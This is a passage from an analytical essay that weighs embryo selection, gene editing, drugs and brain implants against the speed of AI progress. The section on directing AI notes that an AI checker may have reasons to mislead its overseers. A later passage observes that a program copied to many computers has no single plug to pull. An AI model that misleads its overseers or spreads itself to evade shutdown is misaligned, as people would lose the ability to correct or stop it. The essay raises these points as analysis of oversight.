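Kurzweil expected much the same in 2001, on a slower schedule. He recommended linking brains to computers with tiny robots in the brain, and thought this would let people keep up with AI until around the middle of the century. After that, he wrote, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, the hybrid mind would be "99.999…% nonbiological". This didn't bother him, because he saw machine intelligence as growing out of human intelligence and carrying it forward. Anyone who shares that view can say that humanity will have kept pace, but to others it looks more like being replaced.

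When a person and an AI work together, some jobs include a step that only the person can do, and that step limits how fast they can work. If the human steps took a tenth of the original time and the AI did everything else instantly, the pair would be only ten times as fast as before. A competitor who found a way to do the job without the person would easily beat them.

One reply to McCaleb's essay described three stages that each field might go through. First people are better than AI, then people working with AI are better than AI alone, and finally AI alone is best. Chess has roughly followed this path. Twenty years ago a strong player with a computer could beat the computer alone, but today the player adds almost nothing.

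McCaleb suggested a different role for the human half, in which people might become something like the amygdala, a small part of the brain involved in emotion, within a much larger artificial mind. The person would supply the wants and fears while the machine did the thinking. This role doesn't depend on being clever, so progress in AI would not make it obsolete in the same way. But the machine would have to keep acting on what the person wants, and if it reliably did, we would already have most of what people mean by a friendly AI.

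### The cyborg horse

The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It compares enhanced humans with cyborg horses. When Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, someone might have proposed fitting horses with machinery to keep them competitive. A cyborg horse that can keep up with a racing car is possible in principle, but nobody could have built one before the racing car, or at around the same time, even with a head start of two to twenty years on the first mass-market car.

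The supplement argues that even powerful enhancements would not let humans compete with AI. If a person could download experiences from the internet and control ten computers by thought, an AI could do the same things ten thousand times faster while controlling a million computers. Enhancement research might even help AI advance, because AI developers could use partial discoveries about how the brain stores thoughts before biologists could.

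The comparison is a good argument against hoping to win a race with AI. It also illustrates Shulman's point about cyborgs: if you keep replacing parts of a horse until it can do 200 miles an hour, you have probably built a car with some horse parts. But unlike horses, which had no say in whether people built cars, people can still decide how fast to build AI. They may also be able to direct AI without matching its speed, as a rider directs a faster horse.

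### Equal ability, if AI slowed down

At anything like the present rate of progress, enhancement can't make people as capable as AI. Human gains are too slow and too hard to repeat, and most of the ability an implant adds is the machine's rather than the person's.

If AI development halted, every human gain on AI would be permanent, and even one round of enhancement per generation would eventually add up. But the halt would have to be long. A commenter on McCaleb's essay, the one who had left a neuroscience doctorate, wanted about 20 years and thought extra effort would achieve more by lengthening the delay than by speeding up the research. A halt would also deprive enhancement researchers of the better AI tools that McCaleb was counting on, though they could keep the ones they have.

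Catching up might still be hard. AI would not improve during the halt, but it already performs at a high level in mathematics and some kinds of programming. Once the halt ended, the table above would apply again. Equality would last for months or a few years, unless people used the time to make the next machines safe or decided never to build them. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour enhancement, say in their supplement that it is "no substitute" for a halt.

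### Directing a more capable machine

People often direct others who know more than they do. A patient can't perform heart surgery but can decide whether to have it, and can ask for a second opinion. So directing AI may require much less than equal ability, which is the best reply to the cyborg horse argument.

People at AI companies currently direct AI agents without any enhancement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. People are needed partly because the agents are still unreliable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own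 and fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

This arrangement may not last long. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028, when a child conceived today would be about six months old. Any enhancement to help people supervise such a system has to work on adults and be available soon.

Even a modest enhancement could be worth having if it came in time. Noticing one more bad plan in ten would help a human supervisor, even if the AI were a thousand times faster. But a patient who doubts a surgeon can get a second opinion from another surgeon who is about as skilled. Once AI is ahead of every human, only another AI could provide that check, and it may have the same faults or the same reasons to mislead. Nor could people control a superintelligence the way a rider controls a horse, because the rider is the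 more intelligent of the two. Enhancement has a real chance of helping people direct AI that is somewhat more capable than they are, but there is much less reason to think it would be enough for a superintelligence.

### Power to bargain

Musk's comparison with other primates is about bargaining power. Gorillas live in small reserves because they have nothing people need and can't do anything people fear, so doubling a gorilla's intelligence would probably not get it more land.

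For now, humans are in a much better position with AI than gorillas are with humans, because humans own the data centres and power stations and make the laws. This control doesn't depend on enhancement, but keeping it depends on people using their leverage before a machine can do without them. A slightly cleverer population might see the need sooner.

Implants could even weaken the people who have them. Musk wants symbiosis to prevent a monopoly on intelligence, but an implant that gets its intelligence from a company's AI leaves the company in control. It could raise the price or switch the service off, and its customers could do little about it. The plan would work only if people controlled the AI they were connected to, which depends more on ownership and law than on neuroscience.

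Enhancement may do more to change how much power people have over one another than how much they have over AI. *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (de Haldevang, 2018) describes Hawking's last writings, in which he predicted that some people would use genetic engineering to surpass everyone else and take over. If he was right, most people could lose their bargaining power to enhanced humans before they had to negotiate with a machine.

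## Embryo selection and gene editing

Hawking objected that genetic engineering is slow, but he did not say how much cleverer it could make people. Published estimates run from about 3 IQ points, for what a fertility clinic could have offered in 2019, to more than 900, for somebody born with the best version of every relevant gene. (IQ tests put the average person at 100. The standard deviation, which measures how widely people differ, is 15 points, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.)

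### How a score ranks embryos

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them by a tiny amount. To build a polygenic score, researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. At each place where people's DNA commonly differs, they check whether people with one version do better on the tests than people with the other. The size of the difference becomes the variant's weight, so somebody with two copies of a version associated with an extra 0.1 points per copy gets 0.2 added to their score. Researchers add up these contributions across the genome, then test how well the total predicts IQ in people whose data they did not use to build the score. The score's R² is the share of the variation in IQ that it accounts for, from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one.

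Embryologists fertilize the eggs, let the embryos grow for a few days and take a few cells from each. A laboratory reads the DNA and calculates each embryo's polygenic scores. The doctor transfers the top-scoring embryo first and tries the next one if that fails to implant. Most of this procedure is old. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* notes that clinics have tested embryos for single disease-causing mutations for more than two decades. The first child whose parents used polygenic scores, a girl named Aurea, was born in 2020.

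The expected gain in IQ points, compared with picking an embryo at random, is

gain = i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

where n is the number of embryos. The score's predictions vary across the population with a standard deviation of 15 × √R² points. Parents can't use all of that variation, because about half of it lies between families and their embryos are all siblings, which is why the formula divides R² by 2. The remaining term, i(n), is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten draws it is 1.54.

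With ten embryos and an R² of 0.5, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.5, or about 11.5 IQ points. With an R² of 0.1, it is about 5. The table gives the gain for other cases.

| Embryos | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.1 | R² = 0.2 | R² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

Each extra embryo helps less than the one before, because it is less likely to beat the best one so far. Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain.

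### Three estimates for ten embryos

The 11.5-point figure comes from *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). They simulated ten million couples and assumed that predicted IQ would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which corresponds to an R² of 0.5. No existing score was nearly that accurate. Even so, they expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

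In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues used an existing genetic score for IQ. They paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men at random, as if the men were couples, and simulated their children. The score had an R² of only 0.043, so choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points. A typical IVF cycle produces about five usable embryos, which lowers the gain to about 2.5 points.

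These are averages, and any one child could turn out very differently. Karavani and colleagues calculated an example using a more accurate score than any available in 2019. The chosen child of average parents would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125, and about a one-in-four chance of being below average. The researchers also looked at height in 28 large families with grown children. Height scores were much more accurate than IQ scores, but in most families the child with the highest score was not the tallest.

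In April 2026, researchers at Herasight, a company that sells embryo tests, published the newest estimate. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) reports an R² of 0.164 on a short British reasoning test, whereas earlier polygenic scores had not exceeded 0.1.

But an R² measured on unrelated people can mislead parents. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an article on the new companies, explains that some early scores partly picked up genes that were common in well-off families, whose children did well for social reasons. That part of the score doesn't help parents choose between embryos who would grow up in the same house. Researchers can check for this by comparing siblings to see whether the one with the higher score does better.

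Herasight's researchers did this with 4,642 pairs of British siblings, and the score kept about 88% of its predictive strength. They then corrected for noise in the test, which has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. People who take it twice often get different results, and no genetic score can predict those random differences. After both adjustments, the effective R² is about 0.2, which gives a gain of 7.3 points when selecting from ten embryos and 5.5 when selecting from five. Without the correction for noise, the gain from ten embryos would be 5.8 points.

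The correction is reasonable in principle, since parents care about a child's ability rather than about one short quiz. The researchers also got a similar answer from a longer set of tests on American children. But they kept the method for building the score secret because the company sells it. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejection for that reason, and the editors acknowledged that outsiders cannot verify the score's reported accuracy.

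An independent study gives some grounds for caution. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 5,000 British children whose parents' DNA was measured or could be inferred. A child's own genes did affect IQ, and the effect grew with age, but it was clearly smaller than the raw association. At age four, the gap between the two was about 0.15 standard deviations of IQ for each standard deviation of the genetic score. The equivalent gap in Herasight's data was only 0.05. The two groups tested different scores, so both results could be right. Herasight left out data on years of schooling, which predict less well within families, but that can't fully explain the disagreement, because Malawsky and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a score built from cognitive tests.

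They also cite an estimate that common variants account for about 20% of the differences in adult test performance. If so, no score based on those variants could do much better than an R² of 0.2. Herasight's researchers think measurement error in the tests has lowered this estimate and that the true share may exceed 35%, which would put the limit for ten embryos at 9.7 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical newsletter article, puts the gain at about 6 points at most. That is within a point or two of what the company's own data imply, so the two sides disagree less in practice than the title suggests.

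All these figures assume that the best embryo becomes a baby, but often it doesn't. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, worked through two groups of IVF patients and allowed for abnormal embryos, failed implantation and miscarriage. A score that should have gained 3 points from ten embryos gained only 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. A better score would help, but not for couples who end up with only one viable embryo.

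Small average gains can still matter if many people use the technique. A child who gains 7.3 IQ points is about three and a half times as likely to score above 145 as a child whose parents did not select an embryo. If 2% of all children were selected this way, each from ten good embryos, the number of people scoring above 145 would rise by about 5%. At 10% of children, the highest share that *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* projects IVF will ever reach in the United States, the number would rise by about 25%, which would help most research fields but hardly transform them.

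### What parents can buy

Herasight and another American company, Nucleus Genomics, already offer IQ predictions for embryos. Some parents have paid up to $50,000 for genetic tests that included promises to screen for IQ, according to an August 2025 Wall Street Journal report cited in a UC Davis article. A 2026 opinion piece in Live Science criticizes the lack of an agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before clinics use it. The companies are under little obligation to disclose which studies their products rely on, and they rarely face consequences for misleading advertising.

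According to *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025), many other countries allow clinics to test embryos only to prevent serious disease. A couple there could not legally choose an embryo for its predicted IQ.

Parents also get different value for the same money depending on their ancestry. Most genetic research has used people with Western European ancestors, as Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* points out, and the markers in a score may not track the same genes in other populations. Herasight's score kept 66% of its strength in African American children and about 59% in East Asian American children, although the East Asian group had only 136 children. If the same losses apply between siblings, a 7.3-point gain would fall to 4.8 or 4.3 points.

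Embryo selection has one great advantage over every other genetic method, which is that the couple might have had any of the embryos by chance. If the genetic score used to choose the embryo turns out to be worthless, they have wasted their money but still have a normal child.

### More eggs, and generations in a dish

Visscher and colleagues say a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to raise a trait by one standard deviation, which for IQ is 15 points. With the accuracy Herasight reports, about 750 would be enough. No woman can supply 750 eggs, but a laboratory might if researchers could turn human skin or blood cells into stem cells and then into eggs, as they have done with mouse cells. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight calls doing this with human cells a priority, because better scores achieve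 little when a couple has only a few embryos.

A laboratory that could make both eggs and sperm from stem cells could repeat embryo selection over many generations. It could take cells from the best embryos, turn them into new eggs and sperm, combine those, and choose again. A dozen generations might take about a year instead of three centuries, and only the last embryo would become a child. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with first describing the technique in its current form in 2009. *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* traces the idea back to a 1998 paper by the geneticists Chris Haley and Peter Visscher (also the lead author of the 2025 work on editing). *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says genetic technologies of this sort might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever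 lived.

Ten rounds at 7.3 points each would in theory add 73 points, but the real gain would be smaller, partly because each round uses up some of the variation that the next one needs. The score would also become less accurate, because most of the variants in it are only markers, which usually sit close to a variant that affects intelligence but do not affect it themselves. Every time cells form eggs and sperm, they shuffle stretches of DNA, which separates some markers from those variants. After several rounds, the laboratory could have embryos with very high scores but a much smaller improvement in intelligence, and it would not find out until the children were old enough to test.

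Repeated selection would also be strange for the parents. After a few rounds, the embryo would descend from a group of donors and might not resemble any of them. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guessed that the first such embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million and were more than ten years off, possibly decades, because nobody could reliably control the cells at each stage. Making eggs and sperm from stem cells, the obstacle named on the EA Forum page, is still the main one nine or ten years later.

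### Editing many sites at once

Embryo selection can only choose among gene variants the parents carry, while gene editing could add a useful variant that neither parent has and would not need hundreds of embryos.

Visscher and colleagues calculated that, if the technical problems of gene editing were solved, changing ten well-chosen variants would cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, and that of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%. The effects are so large partly because some variants protect strongly against these diseases but almost nobody has them.

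Researchers have found no comparable set of variants with large, beneficial effects on intelligence. A typical variant linked to a complex trait changes it by less than 1% of a standard deviation, or less than 0.15 points for IQ. Raising IQ by 15 points would therefore take at least 100 edits, each correcting one copy of a variant. If each edit had a 1% chance of damaging something important, an embryo with 100 edits would have a 63% chance of at least one such injury.

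Researchers also don't know which 100 copies to correct. Selection works even if a marker is only near the variant that matters, because the embryo inherits both together. But editing the marker alone achieves nothing, and may do harm if the marker has another function. If two edits in ten hit the wrong variant, the expected gain in a trait like IQ falls by about a fifth. Visscher and colleagues think it may take about 30 years before anyone can edit tens or hundreds of the right variants in an embryo, and they say it is highly uncertain whether doing so will ever be practical or desirable.

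The only well-known attempt to edit human embryos that led to births was much simpler. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls after trying to edit a gene to make them immune to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and many scientists called for a moratorium. Since 2015, the US Congress has used the Food and Drug Administration's annual budget to bar the agency from considering any trial that involves editing embryos for pregnancy. Two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, still announced in 2025 that they would work on embryo editing. Both say they aim to prevent inherited disease, and neither is offering to make children more intelligent.

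The law could loosen faster than the science improves. In one international survey that Visscher and colleagues cite, 64% of respondents in India supported editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. Visscher and colleagues suggest that if India allowed it, other governments might do the same for fear of falling behind.

### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

The physicist Stephen Hsu makes the most ambitious claim about how far genetics could go. In Nautilus' *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, he writes that improving every relevant variant at once could raise IQ by very roughly 100 standard deviations, to over 1,000. Hsu co-founded a company that screens embryos for polygenic traits, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Polygenic Traits, Human Embryos, and Eugenic Dreams*.

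A simplified model shows where a number like that could come from. Suppose 5,000 variants affect intelligence equally and each has a good and a bad version, both equally common. Everyone has two copies of each, so a person's genes are like 10,000 coin tosses, with heads for every good copy. The average person gets 5,000 heads, and the standard deviation is 50. A person with all heads would be 5,000 heads, or 100 standard deviations, above average.

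The sum is correct, but the claim goes far beyond the evidence. The luckiest person who ever lived would have had about 5,330 heads, and everything researchers know about these variants comes from people within a few hundred heads of the average. Hsu assumes that each of the next 4,600 heads would help as much as the ones before.

Within the range researchers can observe, the effects of genetic variants do seem to add up. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, a study from December 2025, found a straight-line relationship between these scores and cognitive and educational measures, even at the extremes. People whose scores were three standard deviations above average did one to two standard deviations better than average on those measures. Animal experiments also suggest that most genetic variation adds up. Chicken breeders have pushed growth far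 beyond anything in the flocks they started with, although the birds often have bad legs and weak hearts.

Enhancing the human brain could cause physical problems, as breeding did with the chicken's legs. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and a larger or busier brain needs more blood and energy. Visscher and colleagues warn that an embryo edited for a very large change in one trait might not survive at all. One advocate of genetic enhancement aims for seven or perhaps eight standard deviations rather than as many as possible, arguing that people at about six have existed and were healthy. By that reasoning, aiming for 15 would be a dangerous experiment.

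Many variants also affect more than one trait, so a change that raises intelligence might cause a disease. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. Herasight's researchers compared their score with 20 psychological traits in American children and found that higher scores went with fewer psychotic-like symptoms and fewer signs of ADHD, with no increase in autistic traits. Among British siblings, the one with the higher score tended to be healthier, though no happier. But these people had ordinary combinations of genes, and the results may not hold for someone with thousands of changes that have never occurred together.

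A gain of two or three standard deviations doesn't depend on this extrapolation, and it would produce many more people like the best scientists alive today. Hsu's figure is better read as a sign that genes are unlikely to stop human intelligence from rising than as a forecast of anyone's IQ.

Hsu expects human enhancement and AI to advance each other rather than race. Cleverer people will build better machines, and the machines will help find the genes that make people cleverer still. He thinks enhanced humans will drive this process for the next hundred years, though machines may eventually surpass them. When he wrote this, experts expected human-level AI around 2050, and he suspected even that was too optimistic. AI has since advanced much faster than he allowed for, but genetic prediction has improved less than he expected. He predicted that genetic scores would suddenly become far more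 accurate with data from about a million people. Studies of how long people stay in school have passed that number, and the best published score for cognitive ability still explains about a sixth of the differences between people on the test it was built to predict.

### Waiting for the children

If a couple chooses an embryo this month, the child will be born in 2027, turn 18 in 2045 and perhaps finish a doctorate around 2054. If scientists can't safely edit many variants until 2055, the first edited researchers will start work in the early 2080s. Repeating the selection in a dish removes the wait between generations, but the last child still has to grow up.

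The wait also makes it hard to learn from mistakes. If a company improves its edits every year, it will have treated about 20 groups of children before it knows whether the first group's edits raised adult intelligence.

### Editing adults

Editing the genes of adults would avoid the wait. It is also much less controversial, because the person who agreed to the changes does not pass them on. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes such editing as largely uncontroversial, apart from the usual need to prove that a treatment is safe and effective. British and American regulators have approved one such treatment, for the blood disorder sickle cell disease.

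For that treatment, doctors take blood-forming cells out of the patient, edit them in a laboratory and put them back. Nobody can do this with brain cells, so the editing molecules would have to enter the brain, reach a large share of its roughly 80 billion neurons and make many changes in each without provoking the immune system. Treatments now in use each target a single gene with a large effect. Visscher and colleagues say nobody knows whether the method will ever extend to traits that depend on many genes, especially in tissue as hard to reach as the brain.

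Even perfect delivery might achieve little in adults. Some of the variants that affect intelligence do so by guiding how the brain grows before birth and in early childhood, and correcting them at 40 would probably be too late to change much. Researchers do not know how much of the genetic effect on intelligence comes from variants that still matter in an adult, so nobody can yet give a sensible estimate of the gain.

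### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce bases his whole forecast on adults who edit themselves. He agrees that changing embryos is slow, and expects gains from that route to build up over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. But later this century, he thinks, "biohackers" will rewrite their own genes, use their improved minds to design better editing tools, and then rewrite themselves again. Good's intelligence explosion would happen in living brains, with ordinary software doing much of the calculation. Most people would not need to understand genetics, because they could use simple programs written by someone cleverer.

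One of Pearce's own examples shows how complicated gene editing could get. Researchers gave mice extra copies of the NR2B gene, and the mice learned faster but also became more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person making the same change and then adding a variant of another gene to dull the pain. That could have side effects too, since people who feel too little pain injure themselves without noticing. He accepts that there will be accidents and personal tragedies.

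He also accepts that proper trials of radical genetic enhancement would take decades and that ethics committees would probably refuse them, but he expects biohackers to go ahead anyway. This is the weakest part of the forecast, because the explosion depends on learning from each round, and skipping the trials would not speed up that learning. If one person makes 200 genetic changes and feels sharper a month later, nobody can tell which changes helped, whether any did, or what they will do in ten years, so the next round would be based on guesswork.

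### Why Pearce expects biology to matter

Digital machines can copy and test themselves in hours, but Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, still favors biological enhancement because he thinks a digital computer can never have a unified conscious mind.

Pearce's argument begins with the binding problem. When you watch a red ball roll past, different parts of your brain process its color, shape and movement, yet you see one moving red ball. Brain damage can partly disrupt this, so that some people see objects but no motion, or only one object at a time. If the brain is just billions of separate cells passing signals, Pearce sees no reason why their activity should add up to one experience, just as China would not become a single conscious person if everyone there held hands and passed messages.

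So he thinks something must physically unite the brain, and he suggests quantum coherence, in which the parts of a system share one state. He combines this with the view that experience is what matter is like from the inside. A brain in a single physical state would then have a single experience. Engineers treat such quantum effects as noise and design digital computers to suppress them, and the same program can run on many kinds of hardware, so he concludes that no program could be a unified mind. He calls even the most advanced digital machines zombies that behave intelligently but feel nothing.

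He argues that a mind that feels nothing can't be a superintelligence in the full sense. It could be superhuman at mathematics and still not grasp what pain is or why anything matters. Experience must have effects, he says, because otherwise it could not cause people to talk about it. He rejects uploading for the same reason. You can replay every move of a chess game from a written record, but you can't learn from it how the pieces felt in the players' hands.

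Pearce calls the step from quantum states to conscious experience little more than "philosophical hand-waving" and says elsewhere that his view is not mainstream. The usual objection comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who calculated that the brain's warmth would destroy any large-scale quantum coherence within about a tenth of a trillionth of a second. A nerve signal lasts about ten billion times longer. Pearce replies that consciousness could be a very fast series of these short-lived states, like the frames of a film, and that sufficiently sensitive instruments could one day detect them. No such instruments exist, and he doesn't explain in any detail how such brief states would help the brain function.

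The binding problem is real, however, and has no generally accepted solution. Pearce could be right that today's computers feel nothing even if he is wrong about quantum physics.

Biological minds would not necessarily stay ahead, because an AI system doesn't have to feel pain to prove a theorem or break into a power company's computers. Pearce thinks a machine would need a unified, constantly updated picture of its surroundings before it could threaten people, and that until then somebody could switch it off at the mains. But driverless cars, which on his view have no unified mind, already cope with busy streets, and a program that has copied itself to a thousand computers has no single plug. Pearce accepts that he may be wrong about digital minds, and hopes that people who have improved themselves could then deal with any hostile ones.

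If digital machines feel nothing, as Pearce's theory holds, the redundancy argument applies more to enhancement research than to enhancement itself. Machines could still read genomes, design edits and predict side effects better than any person, and Pearce relies on software to do much of this, so people would have little reason to do that research themselves. But a machine could not report what a new kind of experience was like, so someone with a living brain would have to undergo the enhancement to find out.

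## Drugs, neurosurgery and brain-computer interfaces

Anyone who can't wait for genetically enhanced children to grow up has to improve adult brains. Drugs, weak electric currents, surgery and implants could, in principle, help people who are already working. An argument from evolution gives some reason to expect these methods to work less well than hoped.

### Algernon's law

If a little more of one brain chemical made people much cleverer without harming them, we would probably all have the higher level already. Mutations that raise the level have probably turned up many times, and they would have spread if cleverer people had more surviving children. Since they haven't spread, the extra chemical probably either doesn't work or does some harm. Yudkowsky (1996) stated this as a rule in *Algernon's Law*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage."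 The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which a mouse becomes brilliant after brain surgery and then loses everything it gained.

The rule covers only changes that are both simple and large. It doesn't count against embryo selection, which adds up many tiny effects, because evolution is slow to spread a slightly useful gene. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, note that a mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations, or some 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of the population to half of it. Many slightly helpful variants are probably still spreading. A pill that changes one chemical is much closer to the kind of change Yudkowsky meant.

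Another problem, which Yudkowsky later stressed, is that every part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are. People with Williams syndrome, who lack a small piece of chromosome 7, are extremely sociable and often talk fluently, but some never learn basic arithmetic. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested that their frontal cortex, which is close to normal size in an otherwise shrunken brain, has too much influence over the rest. Enlarging a healthy person's frontal cortex might upset the balance similarly. Yudkowsky wrote that the brain "is not end-user-modifiable". Even if the first change works, later ones may not, because by then the brain is operating far outside the conditions it evolved for.

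Brains adapt to many changes, and people often recover abilities after a stroke. This is only partly reassuring, because a brain that compensates for damage may also compensate for a deliberate improvement and cancel its benefit.

Yudkowsky's 1996 page nevertheless described how to get around the rule by surgery. He guessed that particular emotions call up particular mental abilities, so that frustration helps people design things and despair helps them work out what went wrong. Reasoning is spread across the brain, but many emotions have a fairly compact location that a surgeon can reach. The surgeon would implant a stimulator at one of these locations in a child's brain and leave it running. The growing brain would then devote more neurons to the ability linked to that emotion and fewer to others, producing a specialist with one unprecedented talent and some blind spots.

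He proposed wiring up chimpanzees for a year first, and admitted there was basically no way to predict the side effects. The plan could mean keeping a child in artificial despair for years to test a guess. He wanted informed consent from the children themselves, which young children can't give. No surgeon today offers an operation that makes healthy people more intelligent.

### Where people can improve on evolution

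In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned the evolutionary argument into a question about any proposed enhancement: why have we not already evolved to be that way? When there is a good answer, the enhancement is more likely to be worth having.

One good answer is that circumstances have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in a newborn. A brain that needed more energy could have been fatal to a hunter-gatherer in a bad season, but most people in rich countries can get the extra calories. Caesarean births have also relaxed the limit on the size of a baby's head. A treatment that made the brain grow slightly more before birth might therefore be worthwhile now, although it would do nothing for adults. The gain might also be small. Bostrom and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.4 between brain size and mental ability,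 which implies that brain size accounts for only about 16% of the variation in ability.

People also want things that evolution did not select for. Contraception is one example, since a body that could switch off its own fertility at will would have left fewer descendants. Freedom from boredom may be another. Boredom draws people away from work that brings them no food, status or children, and a mathematician might prefer to do without it.

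Finally, evolution can't produce some useful things. No animal could grow a high-performance silicon chip, so the lack of chips in our heads is no evidence against implanting them. But Bostrom and colleagues sensibly warn that evolution might have achieved the same effect by other means. It could have given people better memories with ordinary neurons, so anyone proposing a memory chip still has to explain why it didn't, and one possible reason is that forgetting is useful.

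Stimulants look promising by this test. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, seems to shift attention toward sustained concentration and away from watching the surroundings. That shift would have been dangerous on the savannah, where a predator might be near, but it is useful in an office.

### Pills and weak currents

In healthy, rested adults, the measured benefits are small. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of single doses. Methylphenidate improved performance on mental tasks by 0.21 standard deviations overall, with the largest gains in recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). Modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved overall performance by 0.12. The analysis found no effect for d-amphetamine.

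An improvement of 0.21 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. If it applied to IQ, it would equal about 3 points, roughly what parents could have gained in 2019 by choosing among ten embryos. But the drug wears off within hours, and doing better on a laboratory memory task is not the same as becoming more intelligent.

The gains also don't clearly carry over to realistic work. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) had 75 students study four short texts and take an exam on them the next day. Students who took only placebos averaged 37.8 points out of 72. Those who took methylphenidate before studying averaged 39.4, and those who took it before the exam averaged 40.9, but differences of that size could easily arise by chance. The results make a large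 benefit unlikely, but with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a benefit as small as the one Roberts and colleagues found.

Stimulants may even worsen performance on harder problems. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave people the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items of different weights and values to make the most valuable load within a weight limit. On methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine or modafinil, people spent longer and tried more moves than on a placebo, but ended with less valuable loads. Their search became more random, and people who had been above average tended to fall below it. If research is like this, the best researchers have the most to lose from the drugs.

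Weak electric currents through the scalp have a similar record. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 trials in which healthy adults practised mental tasks with either a real or a sham current. The real current added 0.19 standard deviations to working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds. The benefit was clear on the tasks people had practised, but on other memory tasks it was smaller and might have been zero. A benefit limited to practised laboratory tasks would have little practical use.

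### Reading the brain

Implants have improved much faster than drugs. The most impressive results come from a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* identifies him as Casey Harrell. Surgeons placed 256 tiny electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to talk, neurons there still fire, even though his muscles can't make the movements, and the electrodes record the activity of individual cells.

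*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) explains how the device turns this activity into sentences. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how likely it is that he is trying to make each English speech sound. A language model then finds the most plausible sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and the computer can read the result aloud in a copy of the voice he had before his illness. He can also move a cursor by imagining hand movements.

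Over 19 months he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, with no researchers present. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. About 53% of the sentences came out exactly right the first time, and about 8% were wrong. When he read sentences from a screen and tried to voice them, the system got more than 99% of words right at 31 words a minute. When he mouthed them silently, which tired him less, it got 96.5% right at 50 words a minute.

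A different implant decodes attempted finger movements. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that two paralysed people used it to type on a virtual keyboard, and the faster one reached 22 words a minute. That man had started at 30 to 40 characters a minute and worked up to 110, according to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*. The decoder's accuracy stayed about the same throughout, so the improvement seems to have come from practice. An adult brain can evidently learn to use a new output, even if it resists other kinds of modification.

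Neuralink announced its first speech results in October 2026. One person with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with 5.8% of words wrong. 江流川 (2026) points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that the company hasn't said whether 75 was an average or a peak, or whether the person knew the sentences in advance. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that the trial will include about six people and that its main purpose is to check for harm from the device or the surgery over 12 months.

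| Implant | People | Words a minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, speech (2023) | 1 | 62 | 23.8% |
| UC San Francisco, speech (2023) | 1 | 78 | 25% |
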